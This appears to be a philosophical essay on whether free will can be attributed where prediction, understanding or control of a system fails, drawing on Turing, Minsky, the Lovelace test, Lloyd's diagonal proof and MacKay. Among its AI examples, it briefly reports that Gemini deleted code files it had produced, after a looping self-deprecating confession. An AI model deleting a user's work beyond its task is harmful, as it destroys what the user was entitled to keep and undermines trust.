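# Free will and the limits of prediction and control: where a threshold for attributing it could lie

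## What is being asked: free will, prediction, understanding and control

Free will is the capacity to choose between courses of action and to control what one then does. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the laws of nature allow such a capacity. A separate question is when people attribute it. They see a will more readily in something they cannot explain, predict or control than in something they can. A few writers have turned this habit into a criterion, under which a system counts as free once an observer can no longer understand it, or can no longer control it. It is not obvious that the habit justifies such a criterion, for humans or for machines.

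In the summer of 2025, a Reddit user left a code editor running on Gemini, Google's large language model, to debug a compiler, and came back to a log full of the model's insults to itself. Over more than twenty failed attempts, the text had gone from cautious optimism to announcing a total mental breakdown, and it ended with "I am a disgrace" written 86 times. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* reports that the user posted the log under the heading "I am actually terrified". Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the same output an "annoying infinite looping bug". Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* mentions an earlier screenshot in which a similar confession came just before Gemini deleted the code files it had produced.

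The heading may have been half a joke. Kilpatrick's phrase labeled the problem but hardly explained why the loop filled up with despair in particular (PC Gamer guesses that the training data held a lot of writing by miserable programmers). Still, the heading fits a mind in distress, while Kilpatrick's phrase fits a defect to repair. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the same split between users of a misbehaving program, who often feel a hostile intelligence working against them, and the programmer who wrote it, who sees bugs and starts debugging.

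Experts can also misread behaviour they can't explain. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM computer that had played one very odd move in the first game. Andy Boyd, of the University of Houston, relays the writer Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence. *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, an article in The Conversation, reports that one of the machine's designers has since said a glitch stopped it from selecting any move it had analysed, so it played one at random. We can only guess how much the move shook Kasparov, but his expertise was in chess, and explaining the move required knowledge of the program.

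### The terms

An action done of one's own free will is "up to" the person who does it, which philosophers have taken to mean either that the person could have done otherwise or that the person is the source of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Free Will* (2002), reports that many philosophers require both conditions and that almost everything about each is disputed, including how it relates to the control that blame presupposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Free Will*, starts with the capacity to choose one's course of action, observes that animals seem to have it too, and narrows the term to persons. The wider definition is better for a question that includes machines, because reserving free will for persons would settle the question by definition.

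Agency is a weaker notion than free will. *Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an agent in the broadest sense as a being with the capacity to act, and the standard conception ties action to intention. Here, agency means the capacity to act towards goals, so a dog that hunts for its ball has agency. Most views hold that agency is necessary but not sufficient for free will.

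Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix a single future. In a textbook formulation from Open Education Alberta's *Existence of Free Will*, a complete description of the past, together with the laws, logically entails every future event. Determinism does not imply that anybody could work out the future.

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% called themselves compatibilists. The best-known argument for incompatibilism is the Consequence Argument. In Peter van Inwagen's version, roughly, if determinism is true, our acts follow from the remote past and the laws of nature. Neither of those is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

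Much of the dispute is about what "could have done otherwise" means. Compatibilists from Hobbes to A. J. Ayer read it as a conditional, meaning that the person would have done otherwise if they had chosen to. This can be true even if determinism is true. But an agoraphobic man who cannot choose to leave the house also meets this condition, because he would go out if he chose to, even though he plainly lacks the freedom to go out. Incompatibilists use a stricter reading, on which something else must have been possible with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed, which determinism rules out. Critics reply that this is too strict, and the argument remains unresolved. Both readings concern the person who acts and the world that person acts in, not what an observer knows. An epistemic criterion, meaning any rule that attributes free will to a system because of what an observer cannot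 know or do about it, therefore departs from both.

### Prediction, understanding and control come apart

"Giving out" can mean several things. To predict a system is to say correctly in advance what it will do, with or without knowing why. To understand it is to have an explanation of why it does what it does, one that also says what it would do if things were different. Outside control is another party's power to make the system do what that party wants. (Self-control, the system's own regulation of its behaviour by its goals and reasons, is a different thing altogether, and a system can have plenty of it while someone else holds the off switch.)

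People can understand a coin toss without being able to predict it. School mechanics explains how speed and spin at launch decide which side lands up, and what a harder flick would change, but nobody watching can measure the speed and spin and calculate the result before the coin lands. A reader commenting on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* used this example to argue that things seem to have a will mainly because we feel we don't understand them, and that unpredictability is secondary.

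Astronomers can predict years ahead where a comet will be and understand why, but they have no means of controlling its path.

The operator of a chess program may not understand its moves and may always lose to it, but can still end the game by switching it off. This control is limited, because the operator cannot make the program produce a particular brilliant move on demand. Anyone who bases a view of free will on control has to say whether the power to stop something is enough control.

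One recent case shows each of these gaps in turn. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's language models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and the company could not at first say why. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch. Some months later, staff found that the habit clustered in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". At that point they could predict where the word was likely to appear but could only partly explain why. Then they found a cause. A reward signal in training, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, had scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the explanation came too late to keep the habit out of that model.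 OpenAI instead used a written instruction to suppress it, which did not require knowing the cause. This is the company's own account, but the order of events shows that explaining a habit and curbing it are separate achievements.

### The epistemic criterion as a schema

With these distinctions in hand, the criterion takes a general form:

> A system S has free will relative to an observer O when O, with resources R, cannot do X to S.

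The resources are information, time and computing power. On this schema, a system has free will only relative to a particular observer, so two observers can disagree about whether it has free will without either being mistaken.

Published versions fill in the letters differently. The LessWrong post tentatively suggests that agency is, in many cases, a manifestation of the observer's inability to explain and predict. *Agency in Physics*, by the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020), defines an "independent agent" as a system whose internal dynamics are too complex for us to reconstruct, and gives the example of a man deciding whether to open a door. A computer that controls the door is only an "internal agent", because we could reconstruct its dynamics even though they are complex. Both texts are about agency, and applying either account to free will would take a further step. Still, the form is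 the same, and it leaves open what X is, who the observer is, and how large the failure must be.

The coin, the comet and the chess program illustrate the choice of X. If X is "predict", the coin qualifies, but if X is "understand", it does not. If X is "control", the comet qualifies.

Rovelli's definition refers to the observer as "us", which could mean physicists now, future physicists, or anyone who happens to be present. The choice of observer matters because Deep Blue was opaque to Kasparov but much less so to the people who built it. The post takes this dependence on the observer to its extreme, granting that human beings are automatons without any agency relative to Omega, the near-perfect predictor in the thought experiment Newcomb's problem.

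How badly prediction fails also matters, though this is easier to overlook. Nobody can predict everything about anything, so if every failed prediction counted, we would have to attribute free will to everything. The post excludes plain randomness, because knowing that a coin lands heads half the time is already a kind of prediction. It requires Knightian uncertainty, where the observer cannot make a useful forecast at all. Whether that condition is met still depends on how much detail the forecast must contain. Weather models are good enough for planning a picnic, as another commenter remarked, but no model can predict what people will say there in more detail than that they will talk about the weather and the food.

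### Where a stranger and a hurricane look alike

We can sort some familiar systems by whether one observer, a householder with no special training, understands them and whether that observer can control them.

| | Can control it | Cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands it** | Thermostat | Comet |
| **Does not understand it** | Chess program | An adult stranger; a hurricane |

The last cell shows a problem with using only understanding and control to attribute free will. Such a rule must give the same verdict for everything in a cell, and this one contains both the stranger, who is the best candidate for free will in the table, and the hurricane. Requiring a larger failure of understanding and control would make the problem worse, because it would exclude the stranger before the hurricane. The householder can guess quite a lot about the stranger, who will probably stop at a red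 light and answer a greeting, but may have no idea where the hurricane is heading.

Meteorologists understand hurricanes, so for them the hurricane belongs with the comet. But hurricanes existed long before meteorology, and it would be strange if they had free will until somebody worked out the physics. A more promising repair is to require that the system already be an agent, with goals of its own. This correctly excludes the hurricane, but only because it lacks goals, so the defender still has to explain what the observer's ignorance adds. The remaining option is to accept that a hurricane can have free will. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, its author comes close to this by denying any absolute difference between true and merely apparent agency. That is at least consistent, though I doubt many people would accept it for hurricanes.

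The hurricane counts only against the claim that an observer's failure to work something out is sufficient for it to have free will. Someone might hold instead that this failure is necessary, so that nothing an observer has fully worked out can be free. A storm can't refute that claim, which would have to be tested with a person whose choices someone else can foresee.

### Saying what free will is, and finding evidence of it

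There is also more than one job for a criterion to do. A driving licence, in List's example, is an indicator that its holder can drive, but the ability does not consist in having the licence. In the same way an observer's failure to explain or steer a system might be what free will consists in, or it might only be a sign that free will is present. (List himself puts the distinction to a different use, treating the success of explanations in terms of beliefs and goals as a sign of agency and not as its definition.)

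An observer's bafflement could define a machine's freedom or only be evidence of it, and the difference shows when the observer learns something. Suppose someone had explained the glitch to Kasparov. If his bafflement defined Deep Blue's freedom, Deep Blue would have stopped being free relative to him once he understood the explanation, even though Deep Blue itself hadn't changed. If his bafflement was only evidence, he would have learned that he had been wrong about the machine. People ordinarily talk as if bafflement were only evidence.

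Treating ignorance as an indicator of free will has its own problems, however. It requires an independent account of free will, which the defining version was meant to avoid. Ignorance must also be evidence of free will. An observation E supports the hypothesis F, that a system has free will, only if E is more likely when F is true than when F is false: P(E | F) > P(E | not-F). Storms and faulty software baffle people as much as other people do, so across all systems bafflement is weak evidence at best. It might be stronger evidence within a narrower class, such as systems that already clearly pursue goals.

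There are five competing views on how to fill in the schema, or whether to reject it. The first is that people properly attribute free will to a system where their understanding of it runs out, and that the attribution holds only relative to them. The second is stricter and requires that no observer could, even in principle, predict what the system will do. The third is that free will begins where outside parties can no longer make the system do what they want. The fourth, List's, attributes free will where the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as an agent choosing between alternatives. The fifth bases free will only on the agent's own capacities, such as recognising reasons and acting on them, and the history that produced them, regardless of any observer.

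## The view that free will is attributed where understanding runs out

The last section of "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report by Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, treats intelligence as an "emotional concept". Turing thought that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. If we can explain and predict what it does, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may therefore judge the same machine differently if one of them has found out the rules it follows. In *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot builds on these remarks to give an account of how Turing thought about machine minds, and extends it to free will.

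The report also describes an experiment in which two weak chess players, A and C, sit in separate rooms. C plays against either A or a "paper machine", which is a third man, B, following written rules with pencil and paper. Turing used a paper machine because programmable computers were hardly available. He had tried something like this experiment, and wrote that C may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he has. Playing such a machine gave "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". B presumably had no such feeling, since he was looking up every move in the rules.

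Turing also says that we lose the temptation to see intelligence in a thing when we see "little underlying plan" in what it does. So failing to understand something isn't enough to make us see intelligence in it; we must also suspect a plan we haven't worked out. This deals with the hurricane better than a criterion based on lack of understanding alone, because a householder who can't tell where a storm is heading has no particular reason to think it is following a plan.

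### Surprise and origination

In his radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a computer's program completely determines its behaviour. He saw two ways to reconcile these facts. Our feeling of free will might be an illusion, or we might really have free will although nothing in our behaviour shows it. In the second case, even a perfect mechanical imitation of a person would be "a mere sham". Turing did not know how anyone could decide between the two, but he said that either way, a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. He then considered how to produce that appearance.

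A designer could make the machine's behaviour random by connecting it to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Turing thought this unnecessary, because it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who does not know its construction. But random-looking behaviour was not enough for him. He wanted the machine to surprise people, and he compared this surprise to a teacher's pleasure when a pupil does something nobody explicitly taught. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something".

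Turing was answering Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed that a properly working machine does only what we order, but he denied that we must know what our orders will lead to. A gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination, and the plant will still grow. Proudfoot documents that many thinkers of the 1940s and 1950s understood free will as self-origination, so asking whether a machine could originate anything was then close to asking whether it could act freely.

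### What Proudfoot's reading adds to ignorance

People are easily surprised. Turing admitted in 1950 that machines often surprised him because he had worked out what to expect in "a hurried, slipshod fashion", and he expected critics to object that the machine deserves no credit for such surprises. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing answered this objection by specifying which observers count and in what circumstances.

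A concept is response-dependent when its definition mentions how people respond under certain conditions. Colour is the usual example: a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Proudfoot's version for free will, where x is a computer, comes to roughly this:

> x has free will if, in the actual world, average educators who are teaching x to generalise from experience find that x appears to be the ultimate origin of its own actions.

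"Average" means only that the educators don't know in detail how the machine works inside. Turing wanted a highly competent schoolmaster who was interested in the project but forbidden by the experimenters to look inside the machine. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a computer that fails it might still have free will on other grounds.

This definition requires much more than ignorance. A teacher whose machine prints gibberish is just as ignorant of its workings, but gibberish does not make the machine seem to be the source of anything. The teacher must fail to understand the machine, but Turing allowed that the teacher may be able to predict it to some extent. Whether the machine has free will also no longer depends on what each person knows. A tomato stays red when a colour-blind person looks at it, and a machine that impresses its teachers likewise keeps its free will when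 an engineer reads the code, because the engineer is not the kind of observer specified in the definition.

As a reading of Turing, this is open to doubt. His words "temptation" and "imagine" imply a mistake. His 1951 talk also leaves open that a machine could appear free in every respect and still be a sham, which should be impossible if appearing free to the right people is enough. Other readers, including Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, connect his mature view with quantum physics. Proudfoot objects that Turing declined to describe a computer with a random element as having free will. Her best evidence is the design of his famous test. A machine passes by fooling an interrogator, which would be unnecessary if the test were of behaviour alone or of inner processing.

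Whoever held it, the view has a problem with its choice of observer. We define red by how things look to people with good eyesight in good light, because they can best tell red things from others. A physicist who knows which wavelengths a tomato reflects still sees it as red and still counts as a normal observer. Turing's schoolmaster, however, qualifies partly because he does not know the machine's mechanism. If learning the mechanism would leave his impression unchanged, there is no need to keep it from him. If it would destroy the impression, a defender of the view has to explain why we should trust the impression he had before. Turing's motive may have been fairness, since a schoolmaster can't look inside a child either. That is a good reason to treat machine and child alike, but it does not show that the child's freedom depends on what the schoolmaster cannot see.

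### Minsky's leftover

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, held in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that anyone who thoroughly understands a machine or a program feels no urge to attribute "volition" to it, while someone who understands it less well has to rely on an incomplete model. He defined a model of a thing as whatever an observer can use to answer their questions about it, so a model can be incomplete for one person's purposes and good enough for another's.

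Minsky's main case is the model that people have of themselves. When they ask how their own minds work, they recognise rules in some areas but not in others. They could attribute the unexplained areas to chance, but being subject to chance feels no more dignified than being controlled by rules. So they postulate another part, a will, spirit or conscious agent. Minsky thought that this part has no structure and that nobody can say anything meaningful about it, because whenever people notice a regularity, they assign it to the part that follows rules. The will is therefore left with whatever people have not explained by rules, which presumably shrinks as they learn more about themselves.

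Minsky also offered a conjecture about why people defend the remainder so strongly. He suggested that children learn to recognise and dislike compulsion, and that when they are told as adults that laws "control" their behaviour, they mistakenly treat those laws as another form of compulsion.

Ignorance explains why the model has a gap, but Minsky needs people's dislike of compulsion to explain why they fill it with a will instead of admitting they don't know. People don't resent compulsion on behalf of software, so his conjecture explains why we claim free will for ourselves much better than it explains why we see it in misbehaving programs. He also thought that such a claim is evidence only of how the claimant models itself, and he expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about free will as people are.

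### Designers who cannot explain

If users are too easily baffled, one remedy is to ask the designers. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) complained that people who build programs for Turing's test know they have merely tried to fool somebody. The paper's Lovelace Test is meant to detect thought and creativity, and it bears on free will because it tests whether a machine can originate something.

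*The Lovelace Test Is Better Than the Turing Test At Detecting AI*, a post by meghan elizabeth on the technology site Slashdot, summarises the test's conditions. The machine must originate something, such as an idea, a novel or a piece of music, that its designers did not engineer it to produce. A program that prints a stored poem fails this condition. The result must not be a hardware fluke, such as one caused by a burnt-out component. Finally, the designers must be unable to explain how their original code led to the result. Deep Blue's odd move against Kasparov fails this last condition because one of its designers traced the move to a glitch.

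A program does not meet the last condition just by surprising its programmer, since programs do that all the time. According to Mind Matters, a website on natural and artificial intelligence, the question is whether the programmer still cannot explain the result in hindsight. The test therefore relies on programmers, whom Turing excluded from teaching the machine.

Even designers' ignorance can be temporary. By the wording of that summary, ChatGPT's goblin habit, which nobody had engineered and no hardware fault had caused, would have had a fair claim to pass until OpenAI's staff traced it to a reward signal. From that day the habit would have failed the test, although the models that produced it were the same as before. (One may doubt whether a verbal tic counts as a creation, but a novel full of goblins would raise the same difficulty.)

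Bringsjord does not trust bafflement that a little checking would clear up. In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), he said that a machine-written novel of the right sort would get his attention, but that he would have to verify the background first, because somebody might have stored passages in the machine, counting on his not knowing Proust. The same sensible caution applies to the designers, who may be unable to explain the novel only because they haven't looked long enough or don't have the right tools. If we discount every failure that more knowledge would fix, "cannot explain" comes to mean "could not explain, whatever they learned", and what the designers actually understand no longer matters.

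According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl had a more practical complaint, that the original test sets no clear or measurable parameters. In his replacement, Lovelace 2.0, the evaluator works with defined constraints and doesn't have to judge whether the machine's output was surprising.

### A robot whose author understands it

The LessWrong post *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* supports its claim with everyday cases. The better a player can predict the characters in a computer game, the less they seem like agents. A nurse told the post's author that nurses learn to avoid getting upset with difficult patients by treating them as something like algorithms that need debugging. The author suspects that people with full insight into their own thoughts would similarly see themselves as less like agents.

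A competitive player of the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Brawl added an example in the comments. He had learned to beat his friends by waiting for the same few reactions and punishing them, until it felt like playing against the computer. Then the best player in his state went through a replay with him, showed him that he had habits too, and told him he played "like a robot, in a bad way".

The coin toss, which we understand but cannot predict, shows that failed prediction is the wrong criterion. Another commenter rejected failed understanding as well. This commenter argued that the friends looked robotic because they were predictably wrong, and that nobody would have called them robots if an expert had been able to follow their thinking and approve of their strategy. The commenter had also written a simulated robot that predictably finds and eats virtual food particles. The commenter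 knows exactly how it works and is still quite willing to say that it has agency, more limited than a human being's but "the same sort of thing".

If that judgement is right, agency does not require anyone's ignorance. A defender can reply that fully understanding the robot removes any freedom but leaves its agency. The example is only about agency, so it does not rule out this reply. But the defender then has to explain what freedom adds to agency, and can't just answer "we don't understand it", because that answer is what is in dispute.

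In a further reply, a commenter proposed the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and suggested that it seems intelligent even to its programmers while they are playing against it. This example is less clear-cut than the robot, because the programmers know the general method but cannot foresee or readily justify a particular move. The post's author maintained throughout that treating something as an agent is more an involuntary reaction to failed prediction than a chosen stance like Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict a system by treating it as having beliefs, desires and some rationality.

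The most useful suggestion came from a commenter who compared two descriptions of the same thing. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a thing is, roughly, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. People assign a mind, on this proposal, when

> K(mechanism) > K(goal).

Describing a chess program's mechanism takes many pages, but saying that it is trying to checkmate you takes one line. A simple thermostat's mechanism is about as easy to describe as its goal, so we gain little by attributing a mind to it. The goal must also help us predict what the system will do. Another commenter suggested that the weather's goal is thermodynamic equilibrium, which is short but doesn't help a resident decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane.

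With that addition, the proposal handles both the baffling chess program and the robot. The robot's programmer can know every line of its code and still find "it is looking for food" the shorter description. Which description is shorter depends on the thing and the language used to describe it, not on how much the observer knows. No general procedure can compute K, so in practice people compare the descriptions they have. Ignorance then matters only because it leaves them without a mechanical description to compare.

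### Two formal treatments

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017), Inés Samengo works out a related trade-off in physical terms. A system that pursues a goal can start in any of many states and ends in one of a few. A self-driving car that reaches the stadium from anywhere in the city does this, but a single trip doesn't show that a car can do it. In terms of entropy (H), which measures how widely a system's possible states are spread, the condition is H(end) < H(start).

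The laws of physics are reversible, so any information the system loses about where it started must move outside it. Whether entropy falls therefore depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper between two chambers of gas who lets molecules pass from right to left but never back. Eventually all N molecules are on the left, though each could have started on either side, so the gas has lost N bits of entropy. An observer who leaves the demon out can say that the gas wants to shrink, but this goal disappears if the observer includes the demon and its memory of where each molecule was, because the entropy then stays constant.

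By this standard, almost any local drop in entropy allows an observer to ascribe a goal. People do not ascribe one every time, and doing so would be a poor strategy because it predicts badly. Samengo thinks they ascribe goals where they see no evident source of the order, or where representing the source would take more effort than the added accuracy justifies. We can't represent everything that happens in a dog's brain, so we conclude that the dog wants to bury its bone.

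This is convincing as psychology, but the thing itself needs very little to meet the standard. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim meets the entropy condition as well as the dog does. On Samengo's account, the two differ because gravity and friction are easy to represent and a dog's brain is not. A commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* found a difference that does not depend on the observer. A dog spends energy to follow its master, while a ball in a bowl returns to the centre on the energy of whatever knocked it away.

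Martin Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, does without the ignorant observer altogether. His thesis asks how a universe that runs on the same laws everywhere can contain agents in some places and not in others. It uses toy universes called multivariate Markov chains, in which many variables change step by step according to fixed probabilities. An agent is an entity that perceives, acts and pursues goals. To find entities, Biehl looks for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For a pattern x, and every way π of cutting it into blocks b, this means

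> min over π of log [ p(x) / ∏ p(x_b) ] > 0,

so that the whole pattern is more probable than its blocks would be if they occurred independently, however one cuts it. Soap bubbles have this property too, as Biehl remarks, and he leaves the pursuit of goals undefined, so the thesis does not yet say which entities are agents. But the theorist who studies such a universe knows all its laws and can still ask where the agents are. If agency consisted in a gap in our understanding, the answer would have to be "nowhere".

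### Why people attribute a will, and what they attribute

Much of the evidence for the view is anecdote and introspection, although psychologists have since tested parts of it with unpredictable gadgets and robots. The view is plausible as an account of what causes people to attribute free will. When a mechanical description is missing or too long to use, a description in terms of goals may be the only useful one, and people who rely on such descriptions will attribute a will to other people, to chess programs and occasionally to natural events such as tornadoes.

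What causes a belief need not be what the belief is about. A creak on the stairs at night may convince somebody that there is a burglar in the house, but "burglar" does not mean "unexplained creak", and turning on the light shows whether anyone is there. Similarly, people may attribute free will to a system because they don't understand it, without meaning by "free will" that they don't understand it. Minsky expected that no free will would be left once the system was understood. The designer of the food-seeking robot understands how it works and reports that it still has something to which the term applies. If the attribution held only relative to somebody who didn't understand the system, it would lapse once they did, as Deep Blue's freedom would have lapsed for Kasparov.

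Applied to people, this view has the uncomfortable implication that getting to know someone well takes away some of their freedom. A nurse who has learned what sets off a patient's outbursts understands him better than his visitors do. If his free will lay in what others fail to understand, he would have less of it relative to her than relative to them. One commenter on the post was glad that a thing's moral status does not depend on "an attribution that I can only make in ignorance".

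## The view that free will requires unpredictability in principle

On a stricter view, a system has free will only if nobody could predict what it will do, whatever information, time and computing power they had. In the schema, O becomes any possible observer and X becomes "predict". If a system were free because somebody failed to understand it, its freedom would depend on who was looking and would end once they learned enough. The stricter view avoids this, so a householder, a schoolmaster and an engineer should all give the same verdict on a machine, whatever each of them knows.

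This version is harder to establish, because seeing a system baffle one observer, as Deep Blue baffled Kasparov, doesn't show that it would baffle every possible observer. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now called Laplace's demon, that knew the state of every particle and all the laws of nature, and could calculate the whole future from them. If the demon could exist, nothing would be unpredictable in principle, and on this view nobody would be free. Defenders of the view therefore need a reason why the demon would fail, and have looked for one in quantum chance, the logic of computation, and the limits on copying physical states.

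### Chance

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, recounts how the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced in 1928 that science was withdrawing its "moral opposition" to free will. The physicist Arthur Compton then suggested that tiny quantum fluctuations could affect the brain if they were amplified. Both later backtracked, because a random event is no more up to a person than a determined one. Lloyd points out that when people can't make a decision, they toss a coin to settle the matter instead of settling it themselves.

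One reply gives chance a smaller role. In the two-stage model that philosophers trace to William James, an agent first generates several options, some of them perhaps at random, and then selects one without any help from chance. This keeps the selection under the agent's control, but it also suggests that the selection, rather than the earlier randomness, makes the choice the agent's own. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a version without randomness, in which a program computes its possible actions and their consequences and then does the one it prefers.

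Eric Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, objects that the two-stage model is too broad because it would also cover a chess program, which generates moves and picks the best. His own model puts chance at the end. An agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another one at random. His example is an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives if it rains, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is nice. On a sunny day it chooses to walk, but a switch may then trip, for reasons partly or wholly unknown to the agent, and start a random choice between driving, cycling, walking and staying put.

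Sanchis concludes that a chess program does not have free will, because it lacks this last step. But a programmer could easily add the step with a random-number generator that occasionally overrides the program's best move. The program would then have free will by his definition, although it would play worse chess. Deep Blue's glitch against Kasparov came close to fitting his model.

### Lloyd's proof that no method predicts every decider

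Lloyd agrees that chance adds only randomness to a decision. His argument works even if the world is deterministic. He assumes that decisions obey the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. He calls anything that makes decisions a "decider" and represents each one as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with fixed rules and unlimited memory. Decider number d receives a description k of a yes-or-no question, then answers yes, answers no, or computes forever.

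A general predictor would be a single program f that gets every case right:

> f(d, k) = "yes" or "no" if decider d gives that answer to question k, and "fail" if it never answers.

Suppose that someone had written f. They could then easily write another decider, g. When g receives a number k, it runs f to find out how decider k would respond to question k, and then does something different. If f returns "yes", g answers no. If f returns "no" or "fail", g answers yes. In a table with deciders down the side and questions along the top, g therefore disagrees with every decider somewhere on the diagonal:

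| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider 1** | **yes** | no | no |
| **Decider 2** | yes | **never answers** | yes |
| **Decider 3** | no | no | **no** |
| **g** | no | yes | yes |

Because g is itself a Turing machine, it has a number of its own. Given that number as input, g answers no if f predicts that it will answer yes, and yes if f predicts anything else. Either way f is wrong about g, so f cannot be right about every decider. This is a small extension of Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt.

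The proof rules out a method that predicts every decision, but many decisions remain predictable. Lloyd adds that no general method can identify which ones. Allowing the predictor some mistakes doesn't remove the problem. Better predictors can fail less often, but each must fail some of the time.

Real deciders have limited time, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a deadline. His example is a dog that has to fight if it has not decided to flee by a certain moment. The decider is allowed T computing steps, and silence at the deadline counts as a no. A general predictor is now possible because it can run the decider until the deadline. But suppose the predictor always finished within T steps. Then g could also finish in time, since it only has to reverse the predictor's answer, and g would be one of the deciders that the predictor must predict correctly. The same contradiction follows, so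 any general predictor must sometimes take more steps than the decider is allowed.

Lloyd concludes that anyone who wants to know another person's decision in advance must do at least as much work as the decider. This is stronger than what he proves. His theorem is about a method that covers all deciders, and it doesn't rule out predicting one particular person with much less work. Lloyd gives an example in his own appendix. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known all along he would.

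The theorem also measures computation in steps, not seconds, so a fast enough computer can take more steps than a brain and still finish first. Lloyd imagines a simulation that shows people their decisions before they have reached them. So the proof does not show that any given person is unpredictable to every observer, which the strict view requires.

### Lloyd's test

The proof also applies to a decider that tries to foresee its own decisions. It has to run through its own process to learn the result, and simulating that process takes at least as long as carrying it out. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free, and he turns it into a test that a decider gives itself:

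1. Am I a decider? (Do I take in what is needed for a decision, process it and produce the decision?)
2. Do I make my decisions by recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe they have free will. The theorem implies that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying.

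A thermostat fails Lloyd's test because, although it is a decider, it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and cannot model anything. Lloyd thinks that the operating system of an ordinary computer or smartphone passes, if someone can add memory when it runs short. It decides which programs run and when to interrupt them. It can simulate other computers, it has to allocate memory to itself as well as to everything else, and it must run its algorithms to find out what they will decide. Engineers could build a trivial device that always answers "yes, yes, yes, no", but this doesn't worry Lloyd, because the test is self-administered and cheating on it would deceive no one else.

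The test concerns whether a decider believes it is free, not whether it is. Lloyd makes this clear in his conclusion, where he says that compatibilists may take his results to justify a central feature of free will, and incompatibilists may take them to explain an illusion. He is less careful when he says that the operating system seems to meet all the criteria for free will itself. Even the claim about belief is a little hasty when applied to phones. An operating system has no result until it computes one, but this does not imply that it has any belief about whether the result was open. The explanation is plausible for people, who do have such beliefs.

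### Predictions that people can defy

The decider g learns the prediction about it and does the opposite, and people can do this too. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, gives the example of a diner who hears a friend predict that she will order paella and orders something else to prove the friend wrong. Even an omniscient friend's prediction would fail if the friend had to say it out loud.

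Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, built an argument for free will on this kind of case in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork and that an observer has calculated what a woman will choose. If she hears the prediction and believes it, her brain changes, so the calculation no longer describes it. The observer might allow for this change and find a prediction that would come true if she believed it. But that prediction is correct only if she believes it, so she makes no mistake if she doesn't. MacKay concluded that before she chooses, there is no description of her choice that she would be wrong to reject, even if an observer who says nothing can foresee it.

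Takács puts a later version of MacKay's argument in symbols. The laws L and the facts S about Peter's brain imply that he will do P. When Peter reads P off a monitor, the facts about his brain become S′, and L and S′ imply some action P′. Takács infers that Peter can never predict his own decisions with certainty. This seems too strong, because P′ and P may be the same action. If we write a(p) for what somebody does after hearing prediction p, an announced prediction can succeed whenever there is some p for which

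> a(p) = p.

Lloyd could presumably have heard his wife predict that he would order the chile rellenos and ordered them anyway. The equation lacks a solution only if the person is determined to defy the predictor.

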